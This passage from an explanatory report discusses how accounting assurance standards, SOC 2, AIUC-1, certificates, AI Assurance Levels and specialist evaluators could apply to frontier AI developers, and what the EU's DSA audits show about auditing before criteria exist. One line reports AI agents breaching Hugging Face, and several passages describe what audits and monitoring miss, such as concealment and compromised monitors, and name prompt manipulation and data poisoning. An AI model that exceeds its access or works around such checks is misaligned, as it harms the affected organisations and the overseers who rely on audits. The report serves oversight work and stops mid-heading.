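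Restrictions on publication matter too. Reuters reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. An accounting firm that gives a qualified opinion has to describe the reason in its report. If the developer could redact that description, readers would know that the opinion was qualified but not why. The firm should settle what the developer can redact before accepting the engagement because, as Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges, there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

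### Outside experts and internal auditors

Few accounting firms employ people who can judge a test for biological weapons risk. Before a firm relies on an outside expert's findings, it has to check the expert's competence and objectivity, agree with the expert on the scope of the work, and examine the assumptions, methods and data behind the findings. It may consider whether specialists generally accept the expert's methods. Specialists often have not yet settled on methods for evaluating frontier models.

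The firm also needs to know who the expert was working for. If the firm hires a biologist to review the developer's tests, she is the firm's expert. If the developer hired her to run the tests, she is the developer's expert, and the firm has to evaluate her work as something the client supplied. Even an excellent evaluator can have reasons to stay on good terms with the developer. According to NPR, METR discloses that it has such an incentive because it gets access to unreleased models and can use products without paying for all the computing power. It otherwise takes no payment from AI companies. Accenture, which is also evaluating Anthropic's models, has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's tools. Neither fact proves bias, but an accounting firm would have to ask about both before relying on the results.

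Finding enough experts is also difficult. Chiodo thinks an audit team must match the development team role for role, because auditors can't audit a role they don't understand. That may be right for an audit of the whole company, but a firm giving an opinion only on release approvals could manage with far fewer specialists.

Some investigators have used AI to make up for a lack of time. After OpenAI's agents breached the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days on site investigating, Mother Jones reports. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". An accounting firm that uses AI to read a developer's logs has to check whether the output is reliable enough to serve as evidence. For example,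 if people check 59 randomly chosen summaries written by the AI and find no errors, the firm can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the summaries are wrong.

Internal auditors may already have done some of the work. Before using it, the firm must consider whether the auditors are competent and systematic, whether their position in the company lets them be objective, and whether the work suits the firm's purposes. An internal team that reports to the board's audit committee can criticise a launch more easily than one that reports to the head of product. The internal teams promised under the White House Accord could eventually be useful. But a team formed in December 2026 could hardly have observed the releases of the previous spring, and it will need time to show that its methods work.

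### Models that change after the report date

A firm that examines the year 2026 might sign its report in March 2027. Under paragraph 61, it must consider relevant events up to the date of the report. If the developer discovered in February 2027 that a fault in its testing software had hidden dangerous results throughout the previous autumn, the firm would need to find out before signing which releases the fault affected.

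After that date, the firm has no duty to keep testing. If it learns of a fact that might have changed its report, such as a forged approval from 2026, it must respond, perhaps by discussing the matter with the developer. A new version released in April 2027 falls outside the period, so the report does not cover it.

A developer can also change how a model behaves without changing the model. Brundage and colleagues call this "configuration drift". A developer might relax a filter, connect the model to a new tool, or send some users' requests to a different model. Any of these changes could make an earlier test result misleading, sometimes within days. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds and let the finding lapse automatically when those conditions change. Automated monitoring would look for such changes between deeper reviews of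 matters that change more slowly, such as governance.

An accounting firm could adopt part of this idea without promising continuous supervision. It could name the exact versions and settings it examined and state that its conclusion does not cover later ones. Readers could then at least tell when the report no longer described the product they were using. For an opinion on release approvals, the rules on what counts as a new release matter even more. If those rules exclude changes to filters and tools, the developer could make a model much more dangerous without needing anyone's approval.

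### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues, who come mostly from research institutes and evaluation organisations, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves. At each level, the auditor gets more access and relies less on what the company says. The last column gives their January 2026 estimates of when each level would be feasible.

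| Level | Main access | Duration | Stated readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | Sending requests to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; some non-public information; the company's written statements | A few weeks to a few months | Achievable now |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Partial access to the internals of key systems; safety documents, decision records and training logs; interviews across several departments | Months at least | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
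| AAL-3, high assurance | Full access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision; continuous monitoring | Several years | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Tamper-evident records across all infrastructure; inspections of facilities at short notice; several independent audit teams | Continuous | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while the two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, would cost several million dollars a year. The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assume that significant investment begins soon.

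The levels are useful for showing what an audit could miss. An AAL-1 auditor would not detect intentional concealment, and an AAL-2 auditor might miss a secret training run or a sophisticated fraud. Even an AAL-3 auditor could be fooled if someone had compromised the monitoring equipment. METR's arrangement with Anthropic seems closest to AAL-2, because some material remains off limits, which would rule out the unlimited authority of AAL-3.

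However, AAL-2 does not remove the problem of outcome evidence. In Brundage and colleagues' example of an AAL-2 conclusion, the auditor has reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules. That is good evidence that the process ran and that the scores were correct, but it leaves open whether the tests measured the danger and whether the rules were strict enough.

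The name of the lowest level, AAL-1, is likely to confuse accountants. Their "limited assurance" is also a lower level of confidence, but an accountant who offers it still needs suitable criteria, cannot rely on written representations alone, and must do more work if they suspect a material error. An AAL-1 auditor, by contrast, takes the company's statements largely at face value. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AAL-1 work would not qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields.

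Accountants choose a level of assurance for a particular statement, which can be as narrow as "an officer approved all twelve releases" or as broad as a report on the whole company. In the AAL scheme, by contrast, a higher level means both more confidence and a broader audit. An audit firm might obtain reasonable assurance about the twelve approvals with less access than an AAL-2 audit requires, because it would not need to examine the inside of a model.

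Similar wording makes confusion more likely. In the example for AAL-1, the auditor tests a system for three weeks and finds "no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". This sounds much like an accountant's limited assurance conclusion, but an accountant would first need criteria for "reliably" and "novel". A board that asks two bidders for "limited assurance" could receive an ISAE 3000 report from one and an AAL-1 audit from the other, so it should name the standard it wants.

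## Choosing a lesser report and knowing what it says

A firm that cannot sign the opinion a developer wants will often offer another kind of report, such as limited assurance, agreed-upon procedures or SOC 2. A SOC 2 report is an examination report on a service provider's controls. The developer may also go to a body that certifies management systems or to an evaluator who follows no accounting standard.

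Each of these reports avoids a different problem. Limited assurance requires less evidence. Agreed-upon procedures leave the judgement to the reader, so nobody has to define "adequate". A SOC 2 report uses existing criteria, but the AICPA wrote them mainly for information security, not for catastrophic risk.

Before settling for a lesser report, the developer should ask whether the firm could give a full opinion on a narrower subject. A regulator may learn more from reasonable assurance that a named officer approved all twelve releases in a year than from weaker assurance about a broader statement.

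### Limited assurance

From paragraph 46 onwards, the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' edition of ISAE 3000 prints the work for the two levels in parallel columns. The main differences are these:

| Stage | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the subject | Consider the process the developer used to prepare its statement | Evaluate the design of the controls over that process, and confirm that they exist by doing more than asking staff |
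| Looking for errors | Identify areas where a material error is likely | Identify and assess the risks of material error |
| Testing | Perform procedures that address those areas | Respond to the assessed risks, and test whether controls worked if the firm relies on them or has no other way to get enough evidence |
| Signs of trouble | Do more work until the firm can tell whether the statement is likely to be materially wrong | Revise the risk assessment and change the planned tests |

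A firm giving limited assurance on release approvals might ask a manager how approvals work, pick three of the twelve releases at random, and compare their approval dates with their launch dates. If exactly one of the twelve lacked an approval, the firm would have a 75% chance of missing it. If it did miss it, the firm could truthfully write that nothing had come to its attention suggesting that the developer's statement was materially wrong.

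That sentence covers only what came to the firm's attention, which depends on how hard the firm looked. Many readers will take it to mean that the firm searched thoroughly and found no problem. The reader has to check the report's description of the work to see whether the firm looked at three releases or all twelve.

Choosing the lower level of assurance does not help a developer with vague criteria, because criteria that are unsuitable for one level are unsuitable for the other. The same is true of the subject. If two teams cannot agree on whether safeguards were "adequate", reviewing fewer documents will not help them agree. The firm must also expect to obtain a *meaningful* level of assurance, which is one likely to raise users' confidence by clearly more than an inconsequential amount. A firm that could interview only staff chosen by the developer would probably not reach that level.

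A developer also cannot use limited assurance to escape a bad result. Suppose a firm has agreed to give reasonable assurance and finds three late approvals among the twelve releases. The developer then asks it to switch to limited assurance. Under paragraph 29, the firm must refuse unless the change has a reasonable justification, and the IAASB does not accept a lack of evidence as one. Even if the firm agreed to the change for a good reason, it could not disregard the evidence it already had, including the three late approvals.

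Limited assurance is most useful when the criteria are precise, the evidence exists, and the users have decided to accept a larger chance of error. A board might want it for the first half of the year, before an examination of the whole year. It seems a poor choice for a public report on catastrophic risk. In its comments on the AICPA's 2026 draft, GAO makes the general point that if a review does not give enough assurance, the answer is to perform an examination.

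### Whether American firms can offer a review

American firms may not be able to offer limited assurance on governance controls. AT section 601, the PCAOB's standard on compliance attestation, barred practitioners from accepting a review of either a company's compliance with specified requirements or the effectiveness of its internal control over compliance. That wording applied to fiscal years beginning before June 2014.

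A report on release approvals could fall under both prohibitions. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, so a statement that the developer followed the framework is also a statement about legal compliance. The approval process is a control that helps the developer comply.

Before offering a developer a review, a firm should check whether AT-C section 210, which contains the AICPA's current rules for reviews, has a similar bar. Until it has checked, it is safer to assume that the bar still applies. The February 2026 draft may not lift it, since the Journal of Accountancy describes changes to evidence, procedures and modified conclusions in reviews but mentions no new freedom to review compliance or internal control.

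If the bar applies and the AICPA's board keeps it, an American firm would have to choose between a full examination and agreed-upon procedures. A firm in London or Kuala Lumpur could offer limited assurance on the same approvals, because the preconditions in ISAE 3000 do not include that bar. A developer with offices in several countries could then get a limited assurance report abroad but not from an American firm, so readers would need to know which standard the firm had followed.

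The case for a bar like this is fairly good. Controls produce few figures that a firm could check with analytical procedures, so a firm reviewing controls would rely largely on what managers told it, unless it also performed the other procedures the 2026 draft would require.

However, the draft would not require a firm performing a review to obtain evidence that the information it uses is accurate and complete. When reviewing release approvals, the firm could therefore miss any model that staff had left off the list.

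A standard-setter could write a special section requiring more work in reviews of AI governance, but the GAO would probably object. In a comment on sustainability reports, it calls a subject-specific review standard that requires substantially more than inquiries and analytical procedures "an undesirable precedent", and worries that readers would think such a review gave more assurance than other reviews. The same reasoning applies equally to AI.

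### Agreed-upon procedures

Agreed-upon procedures produce findings rather than an opinion, so the firm does not need a benchmark for the overall quality of a developer's risk governance. The international standard for them is ISRS 4400 (Revised), and the American one is AT-C 215.

Some accounting firms already sell this service for AI. *AI Accuracy*, a page from the American accounting firm Sensiba, describes reports under AT-C 215 in which the client specifies which aspects of its AI to test. The procedures can include recalculating a model's accuracy on a sample, inspecting training and validation documents, reviewing governance and oversight, and examining how the client monitors its models for drift, a gradual change in performance.

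These procedures vary in precision. Two firms that recalculate a model's accuracy from the same data should get the same number. But if a developer asks two firms to "review" its oversight structure, one might read the organisation chart while the other interviews the board. Before signing the contract, the developer should have a vague item like this rewritten as specific steps, such as "obtain the minutes of every safety committee meeting in 2026 and list the members present".

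Here are three procedures that a frontier developer might agree with a firm. The procedures and findings are invented.

| Procedure | Finding |
|---|---|
| For each of the 12 models in the release system for 2026, compare the launch date with the date of the named officer's approval. | For 11 models, the approval came before the launch. One model launched on August 14, and its approval was dated August 16. |
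| From the complete log of the March biological safeguards test, recalculate the share of dangerous requests that the model refused. Compare it with the share in the developer's safeguards report. | The log contained 5,000 requests and 4,931 refusals, or 98.6%. The safeguards report gave 99.2%. |
| Select 40 accounts at random from the 612 with access to model weights on December 31, 2026. Compare the holders' names with the staff list for that day. | The staff list contained 38 of the 40 names. |

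The firm's report would stop there, leaving the reader to work out what the findings mean. The late approval might be a clerical slip, or someone might have launched the model without permission. The model answered 69 dangerous requests when the safeguards report implied about 40, though the difference is only 0.6 percentage points. The two missing names might belong to contractors who were entitled to access, or to former employees, in which case about 30 of the 612 accounts could have the same problem if the sample is typical.

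A regulator with technical staff could ask the developer about each of these and probably get answers, but a member of the public could not. Even the regulator would not learn from the second procedure whether the 5,000 requests were difficult enough to show anything about what a determined attacker could do.

The larger weakness is that the developer chooses the procedures. If it suspects that former staff still have access to the weights, it can leave out the third procedure. The report would then contain two accurate findings and no sign that a procedure had been left out. Sensiba presents the client's freedom to choose as an advantage, and it is one for a company that wants to answer one customer's specific questions. For a public report on severe risks, it would be better if a regulator, an insurer or an independent board committee chose the procedures.

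Firms' advertising may also lead readers to trust these reports more than they should. Sensiba offers its report in response to the question "How do we know your AI can be trusted?" and says the report can shorten sales cycles and lower legal liability. The page states that the engagement differs from an opinion or a certification, but it also uses the words "attestation" and "independent validation". A buyer who isn't an accountant could easily conclude that the firm had judged the AI trustworthy. In an agreed-upon procedures report, a firm can state that it found 11 approvals dated before launch, but it can't conclude that the approval process works or that the AI is trustworthy.

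The GAO also notes in its letter that the paragraphs of section 215 cited in the AICPA's draft do not require the firm to restrict its report when only certain parties have the criteria. A developer might therefore show customers the finding that its log and its safeguards report differ by 0.6 points, although the customers have never seen the test. The firm can prevent this by agreeing on restrictions with the developer in advance.

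### What a SOC 2 report covers

A SOC 2 report gives a full positive opinion. Firms can sign it because the AICPA publishes the Trust Services Criteria, so they don't have to invent their own benchmark. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) lists the five areas the criteria cover: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Roughly, these concern whether a company keeps intruders out, keeps its service running, processes data completely and accurately, protects confidential information, and handles personal data properly. According to Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 FAQs how to enhance SOC 2 compliance*, every SOC 2 report must cover security, and the company chooses whether to add the other four.

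Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* (2026) explains that a Type I SOC 2 report covers the design and implementation of controls on one date, while a Type II report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period. Suppose a developer has a rule that departing staff lose their access to customer data within a day. A Type I report could show that the rule and a system to enforce it existed on June 30, and a Type II report could also show that the system removed access on time from January to June.

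Examiners mostly treat AI like other software. Schellman's *What Does the AICPA Require of Artificial Intelligence?* (2023, updated April 2026) notes that AI systems share features with ordinary computer systems, such as user access controls and IT infrastructure. The firm would therefore evaluate their security and privacy controls in a similar way, after learning how the application handles data and how its owner has configured it. The article also notes that the AICPA has published no authoritative requirements specifically for AI.

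This is valuable to a business customer, such as a hospital that sends patient records to a chatbot and wants to know who can read them. But the hospital would learn very little about whether the chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon, because a model can give dangerous answers over a secure connection. State of AI, an unsigned online guide, puts model safety and alignment entirely outside the scope of SOC 2.

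The guide also describes the SOC 2 reports that two frontier developers held in April 2026. OpenAI's report covered its platform for software developers and the business and education versions of ChatGPT, from January 1 to June 30, 2025. It did not cover the free version or ChatGPT Plus, and left out processing integrity. Anthropic's report covered its interfaces for software developers and its web applications, among other services. Because the guide is anonymous, a buyer should confirm these details in the reports.

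If the guide is right, the OpenAI report that customers could read in April 2026 covered controls in a period that had ended nine months earlier, and it did not cover the free version of the product.

The security part of SOC 2 does bear on catastrophic risk, because a thief who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards, and good security controls make theft harder. The reader has to check whether the examination covered the computers that hold the weights. The scope of a SOC 2 report usually follows what customers buy, so it might include the servers that answer customers' questions but not the research systems where staff train the next model, which may be the one most worth stealing.

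A reader should also find out who performed the examination. According to the Journal of Accountancy (2026), technology vendors have made SOC reporting more efficient in some ways, but their arrival has also led to promises of "fast and easy" reports. Published criteria make it possible to do the work well and to criticise firms that do it badly, but they cannot ensure that a firm asks hard questions.

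### Adding AI to SOC 2

The AICPA is revising the Trust Services Criteria. In October 2026 it published a draft with new "points of focus", the considerations that help companies and examiners apply each criterion. Umesh reports that some of the new points cover AI governance, model monitoring, training data management, and whether companies disclose that AI produced an output. Others cover the risks of automated decisions, prompt manipulation (tricking a model through its input), and data poisoning (corrupting the data it learns from).

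Several of these would help. An examiner who looks at prompt manipulation might discover that a customer service agent will reveal one customer's data to another. But none of the reported topics concerns the capabilities that worry legislators most, such as help with biological weapons, or the decision to release a model with those capabilities. "AI governance" could in principle include release decisions, but someone would still have to write down what a good release decision requires.

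The AICPA will accept comments until January 15, 2027. If it approves the criteria, they will apply to engagements that start on or after December 31, 2027, although firms may adopt them earlier. In November 2026 it also proposed new criteria for how a company describes its system in a SOC 2 report (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). The description is important for an AI developer because readers learn from it which models and computers the examination covered.

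Companies that don't want to wait can buy a "SOC 2+" report, in which the firm also examines controls against a framework outside SOC 2. Baker Tilly's example is NIST 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls. Adding availability or privacy does not make a report SOC 2+, because those are already part of SOC 2. BDO's *From AI innovation to AI Assurance* recommends that service providers use SOC 2+ to cover risks specific to AI.

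The addition is only as good as the framework the company adds. If a developer added its own rule that safeguards must be "adequate", the firm would have the same problem with that rule as in a separate engagement. The good part of the report may also make the weak part look better, because a reader who trusts the opinion on access controls may not notice that the AI section has much looser criteria.

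The most prominent addition so far is AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as sending emails or changing files. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched it in 2025. In October 2026, Bramwell reported in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the AICPA and AIUC had created a joint offering, which they call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes the offering as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1.

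An AIUC-1 assessment tests behaviour as well as paperwork. Schellman (2026), the first firm that AIUC authorised to audit against the standard, says that certification involves thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents and that AIUC repeats its tests every quarter. AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while Schellman collects the audit evidence and reports on it. Sensiba (2026) says that auditors also look at production code, configurations and logs. For its accreditation, Sensiba assessed Cresta, which sells AI for customer service, while AIUC watched.

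This seems more informative than SOC 2 alone for a company buying a customer service agent. But AIUC-1 assesses individual agents and agent systems, not how a frontier developer decides whether to release a new model. A regulator could not learn from Cresta's certificate whether the company that built the underlying model had tested it for dangerous capabilities.

*What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes other problems with the standard. It doesn't define "AI agent", so a vendor decides which of its products to certify. The vendor also chooses its auditor. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates, accredits the auditors and sells insurance that depends on certification. The article compares this with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies they rated.

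AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money if a certified agent causes damage. This is a fair reply for ordinary losses, such as those from an agent that issues thousands of mistaken refunds. It is less convincing for a catastrophe, because the damage could be far more than an insurer had agreed to pay.

An accounting firm also could not treat AIUC-1 as established criteria just because at least 60 security executives belong to the consortium behind it. The firm would need to know whether the experts followed a transparent process. The AICPA's involvement will probably make more firms willing to use the standard, but they should still check whether each requirement is suitable.

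### Certificates and evaluators' reports

A certification body issues an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to an organisation whose system for managing AI meets the standard's requirements within a stated scope. The certificate does not come from an attestation engagement. The organisation sets its own risk limits, so the certification body does not need criteria for how much risk is too much. The certificate therefore does not show that the organisation's models are safe, and its scope may not include the team that trains them.

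Accounting firms sell these certificates too. Schellman and Sensiba both certify organisations to ISO/IEC 42001 alongside their SOC 2 work, so the same firm's name can appear on a certificate and on an opinion. A reader who knows the firm from its opinions may assume that the certificate involved the same work.

Specialist evaluators have the most freedom. METR, which examines Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, can investigate a danger that no rule covers yet. It can report that a safeguard looks weak and explain why, even if no criterion requires a stronger one. An accounting firm that performs agreed-upon procedures could report only the test results.

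The arrangement between Anthropic and Accenture works similarly. According to CNA, the companies announced it on September 18, 2026, and each committed at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for independent evaluation. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will attack the models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic says evaluators embedded in a company can "verify that it is keeping its safety commitments, and identify blind spots."

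Verifying commitments sounds much like giving a compliance opinion, but CNA mentions no assurance standard that the evaluators will follow and no opinion that they will sign. They may still do excellent work, but a reader cannot assume that they will use criteria another team could apply in the same way, or a fixed threshold for enough evidence. The money also raises a question about independence. An accounting firm that invested in a joint programme with a client would have to consider whether it could still examine that client.

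Some readers will see the words "independent evaluation" on an evaluator's report and assume that an auditor has approved the company. Others may dismiss a report because no accountant signed it, even though it contains the best available evidence on what a model can do. The reader should check what the evaluators had access to, which tests they ran, who paid them and what the developer could remove from the report. The AI Assurance Levels are one attempt to convey some of this in a single grade.

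An accounting firm can also give its views in a consulting report. Under paragraph 8 of ISAE 3000, a professional opinion from which a reader might derive some assurance falls outside the standard only if it meets four conditions. The opinion must be incidental to the wider job, the report must restrict its use to named users, those users must have agreed in writing that the work is not an assurance engagement, and the firm must not present it as one. A firm that advises a developer on its release process could therefore tell the board that the approvals seem well organised. If the developer quoted that opinion in a press release, it would give the public a view that the firm had restricted to the board.

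### Why firms offer these reports

One of several reasons firms have given publicly is that existing reports do not cover customers' questions about AI. Sensiba says SOC reports focus on IT controls and do not validate a model's accuracy or check it for bias, and that its agreed-upon procedures fill that gap. Chris Roe, a partner at the firm, says most governance frameworks cannot keep up with how fast clients are deploying agents.

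Legal caution about the word "assurance" is another reason for a softer title. Danielle Supkis Cheek of Caseware told the Journal of Accountancy that the term is regulated in many cases, and that her company calls its product an "evaluation report" because a provider can misuse the term in some places. A softer title may therefore reflect local law rather than the quality of the work.

Firms also want the business, and are fairly open about it. When Schellman became an AIUC-1 auditor, its chief executive, Avani Desai, said the partnership let the firm offer "the most complete suite of AI certification services on the market".

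None of these statements explains why a firm would decline to give an opinion on frontier risk governance and offer something else. The firm most likely lacks enough evidence or suitable criteria, as the AICPA and CPA Canada's 2025 paper on AI assurance would suggest. Fear of lawsuits probably contributes too. The developer might also prefer the alternative, since choosing the procedures lowers its risk of an embarrassing result. These are inferences, and they would be hard to confirm because firms rarely announce the work they turn down.

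A developer can partly test a firm's reasons for declining to give an opinion. If the developer has precise rules on release approvals and complete records, missing criteria would not explain a refusal to give an opinion on those approvals. A firm that still offers only agreed-upon procedures should be able to say what else is stopping it. It may lack the expertise or have a conflict of interest, and the developer could then look for another firm. If the firm says it is worried about liability, the developer knows that better criteria alone would not change the firm's mind.

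### Which report to ask for

The choice depends on what the users need to know and on whether suitable criteria exist for it.

| Situation | Report to ask for | What it leaves open | What a good result does not mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the subject has precise criteria and good records | Reasonable assurance on that part | Everything outside that part | The developer manages catastrophic risk well |
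| The criteria are suitable, the users accept a larger chance of error, and the firm's standards allow a review | Limited assurance | Errors that a fuller examination would probably have found | The firm searched thoroughly and found nothing wrong |
| The users know which facts they want and can interpret them | Agreed-upon procedures, preferably ones the users wrote | What the findings mean, and anything not on the list | The firm has approved the developer's controls |
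| Customers worry about data and security | SOC 2, Type II | The model's behaviour, and systems outside the description | The AI is safe |
| A business wants to know whether an agent resists common attacks | SOC 2 combined with AIUC-1 | How the developer decides which models to release | The underlying model has no dangerous capabilities |
| Users want to see that a company has a working routine for managing AI | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Whether the company's risk limits are strict enough | Someone has tested the models |
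| Users want to know what a model can do and how its safeguards might fail | Specialist evaluator's report | Whether another evaluator would agree, and what the developer withheld | The company has passed an audit |
| Users want an opinion that the risk of catastrophe is acceptably low | None yet | The limit on acceptable risk, and a way to measure against it | Not applicable |

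## When a law orders the audit before the criteria are settled

A legislature can order an audit of AI developers before anyone has written suitable criteria for it. Illinois did so in July 2026, and its law requires large frontier developers to start hiring auditors in January 2028. The European Union did much the same for large online platforms a few years earlier. Auditors there published two rounds of reports in 2024 and 2025, which give some idea of what Illinois can expect.

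### What the standards allow

The presumption that criteria in a law are suitable helps only if the law contains criteria. Many statutes set a duty without a benchmark for judging whether someone has met it, so a firm still has to test against an undefined word such as "effective".

If the criteria fail that test, the firm may still accept the work when a law requires it to, but it cannot claim compliance with ISAE 3000. This exception might cover a state auditor whom a statute orders to examine a public programme. The Illinois and European laws, however, require a company to hire an auditor but do not require any particular firm to take the job. A private firm that finds the criteria unsuitable therefore seems to have no basis for accepting the work as an assurance engagement. It can decline, accept only the part that has suitable criteria, or offer a report that gives no assurance.

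Some laws also prescribe the wording of the report. When they do, paragraph 30 of the FRC text requires the firm to consider whether readers might misunderstand the conclusion and whether an explanation in the report would prevent this. If it would not, the firm must decline the engagement unless the law requires it to accept. For example, if a law made auditors choose between "safe" and "unsafe", a firm that had tested only approval records would be unlikely to correct the impression that "safe" gives by adding an explanation late in the report.

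If an accounting firm refuses the audit, another kind of firm can do it, because neither law reserves the work for accountants. Tech Policy Press reports that in the first European round, the consultancy FTI Consulting audited X and a smaller firm, Holistic AI, audited Wikipedia. An accounting firm therefore has good reason to look for parts of the audit it can accept before it declines.

### How the European audits work

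The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's law on online services. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each of these services must pay for an independent audit every year, as Google (2025) explains in a report on its own audits.

Some of the duties are simple, such as naming a point of contact for the authorities, but Articles 34 and 35 impose much broader ones. They require a platform to assess the "systemic risks" of its service, such as harm to minors or to fundamental rights, and to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. These two articles are probably the closest existing parallel to a law that requires AI developers to manage catastrophic risk.

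The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the detailed rules. Auditors must reach a reasonable level of assurance, which the Commission defines as high but not absolute. For each duty, they give a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative".

The Commission left the first attempt at defining words like "effective" to the platforms. Before the audit starts, a platform must give the auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance, and the auditor should base the audit criteria on them. The platform therefore has a large say in the criteria, though it may not influence the auditor's choice of methods.

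For example, a platform must promptly tell people who report illegal content what it decided. Suppose one platform sets itself a limit of 24 hours and answers in 30, while another sets itself a limit of seven days and answers in six. The slower platform gets the better conclusion because it met its own benchmark. An auditor who considers seven days too slow can say so, but under the Commission's guidance the conclusion is still "positive with comments".

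A firm that also follows ISAE 3000 must decide for itself whether the platform's benchmarks are suitable, so it could reject the seven-day limit. It would then have to explain why it departed from the Commission's recommended approach.

The published report on YouTube shows how one company handled this. EY audited YouTube and four of the seven other social media platforms in the first round, according to the DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025). The version of the YouTube report that Google (2024) published lists management's own conclusions on each part of the law. This approach resembles an assertion-based examination.

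The list marks some duties as "partial compliance (negative – except for)". Accountants use "except for" in a qualified opinion. The Commission's three labels do not include a qualified opinion, so a limited exception and a complete failure can both be labelled "negative". KPMG notes that the "negative" reports in the first round included both adverse and qualified opinions.

### What the auditors concluded

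KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the two rounds. KPMG audits some of these platforms, so it knows the work well but is not a neutral judge of it. The percentages below appear to exclude duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion.

| | First round, 2024 | Second round, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Duties with a positive conclusion | 72% | 79% |
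| Duties with a positive conclusion and comments | 17% | 15% |
| Duties with a negative conclusion | 11% | 6% |
| Overall result | 18 of the 19 reports contained negative conclusions | 19 negative, 1 positive, 1 positive with comments, 2 without an overall opinion |

Two other services, Temu and XNXX, should have been part of the second round, but Compact notes that their reports were missing.

The overall opinions look far worse than the conclusions on individual duties. In most cases, failing one duty seems to have been enough for a negative opinion. A reader who sees only that 19 of 23 services failed cannot tell a platform with one late notice from one with serious problems.

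The results for individual duties are more useful, especially for two duties in the rules on systemic risk. Platforms must keep the documents that support their risk assessments. Calculating from KPMG's percentages, auditors gave 20 of the 23 services a positive conclusion on this duty, 2 a positive conclusion with comments and 1 a negative conclusion. Platforms must also take effective measures against the risks. On that duty, auditors gave only 7 positive conclusions, 10 positive with comments and 2 negative, and reached no conclusion on 4 services.

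The auditors were much more willing to fail a platform on a concrete duty. In the second round, 43% of reports gave a negative conclusion on the duty to tell people promptly about decisions and how to challenge them. This is probably because an auditor can prove that a notice was late but has no agreed way to prove that a safeguard was ineffective. KPMG similarly attributes the many comments on Articles 34 and 35 to "broad and subjective interpretation" and sees a need for more guidance. Platforms may instead be better at reducing systemic risks than at sending notices, but that seems less likely.

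Auditors also seem to have assessed platforms' procedures, which is easier than assessing whether their measures work. The DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) found that first-round auditors checked whether platforms had documented a formal process, linked each risk to a measure, and kept paperwork that broadly matched the law. These checks are reasonable, but a platform could pass all of them with measures that barely reduce the risk, and it would still receive a positive conclusion on its duty to mitigate risk effectively.

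### The same facts and different opinions

In the second round, the lack of criteria showed most clearly in the audits of platforms that the Commission was already investigating. X's auditor gave only positive conclusions on individual duties, some with comments, but gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of open investigations. The auditors of Facebook and Instagram, in a similar position, gave no overall opinion.

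Auditors had fairly good reason to be cautious. The Commission may be about to decide what a vague duty means in a particular case, and an auditor who reaches a conclusion first could soon turn out to be wrong. But readers then get no conclusion about the platforms that worry the regulator most. The DSA Observatory counted four such disclaimers on the systemic risk duties in the first round of audits.

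A positive conclusion doesn't protect a platform from the regulator either. In December 2025 the Commission fined X partly because its public ad archive lacked essential data and was hard to access. X's second-round audit contained no negative conclusion on any duty. The audit and the Commission's case may have covered different periods, so both could be right, but the fine would have surprised anyone who had relied on the audit.

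Other differences are harder to interpret. Wikipedia had no negative conclusions in the first round but the highest share of any service in the second. KPMG's counting method may explain part of this change, because Wikipedia's auditor gave one conclusion per article of the law and KPMG applied that conclusion to every duty in the article. Deloitte, another DSA auditor, found after the first round that platforms had interpreted the law's terms differently. A change in a platform's results could therefore reflect its conduct, its benchmarks or its auditor.

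The Commission has limited expectations of these audits, which it describes as one of several sources of information that regulators can use. By KPMG's count, the Commission has also sent platforms 58 requests for information, most often about systemic risk, and opened 15 investigations.

The European Commission has also started to supply better benchmarks. In July 2025 it published guidelines on protecting minors, and KPMG expects auditors to use them as the main benchmark for platforms' duty to protect minors, starting with the 2025/2026 audits. Before the guidelines, auditors had no consistent way to test whether a platform's protections for minors were "appropriate and proportionate".

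### Was it a mistake to audit first?

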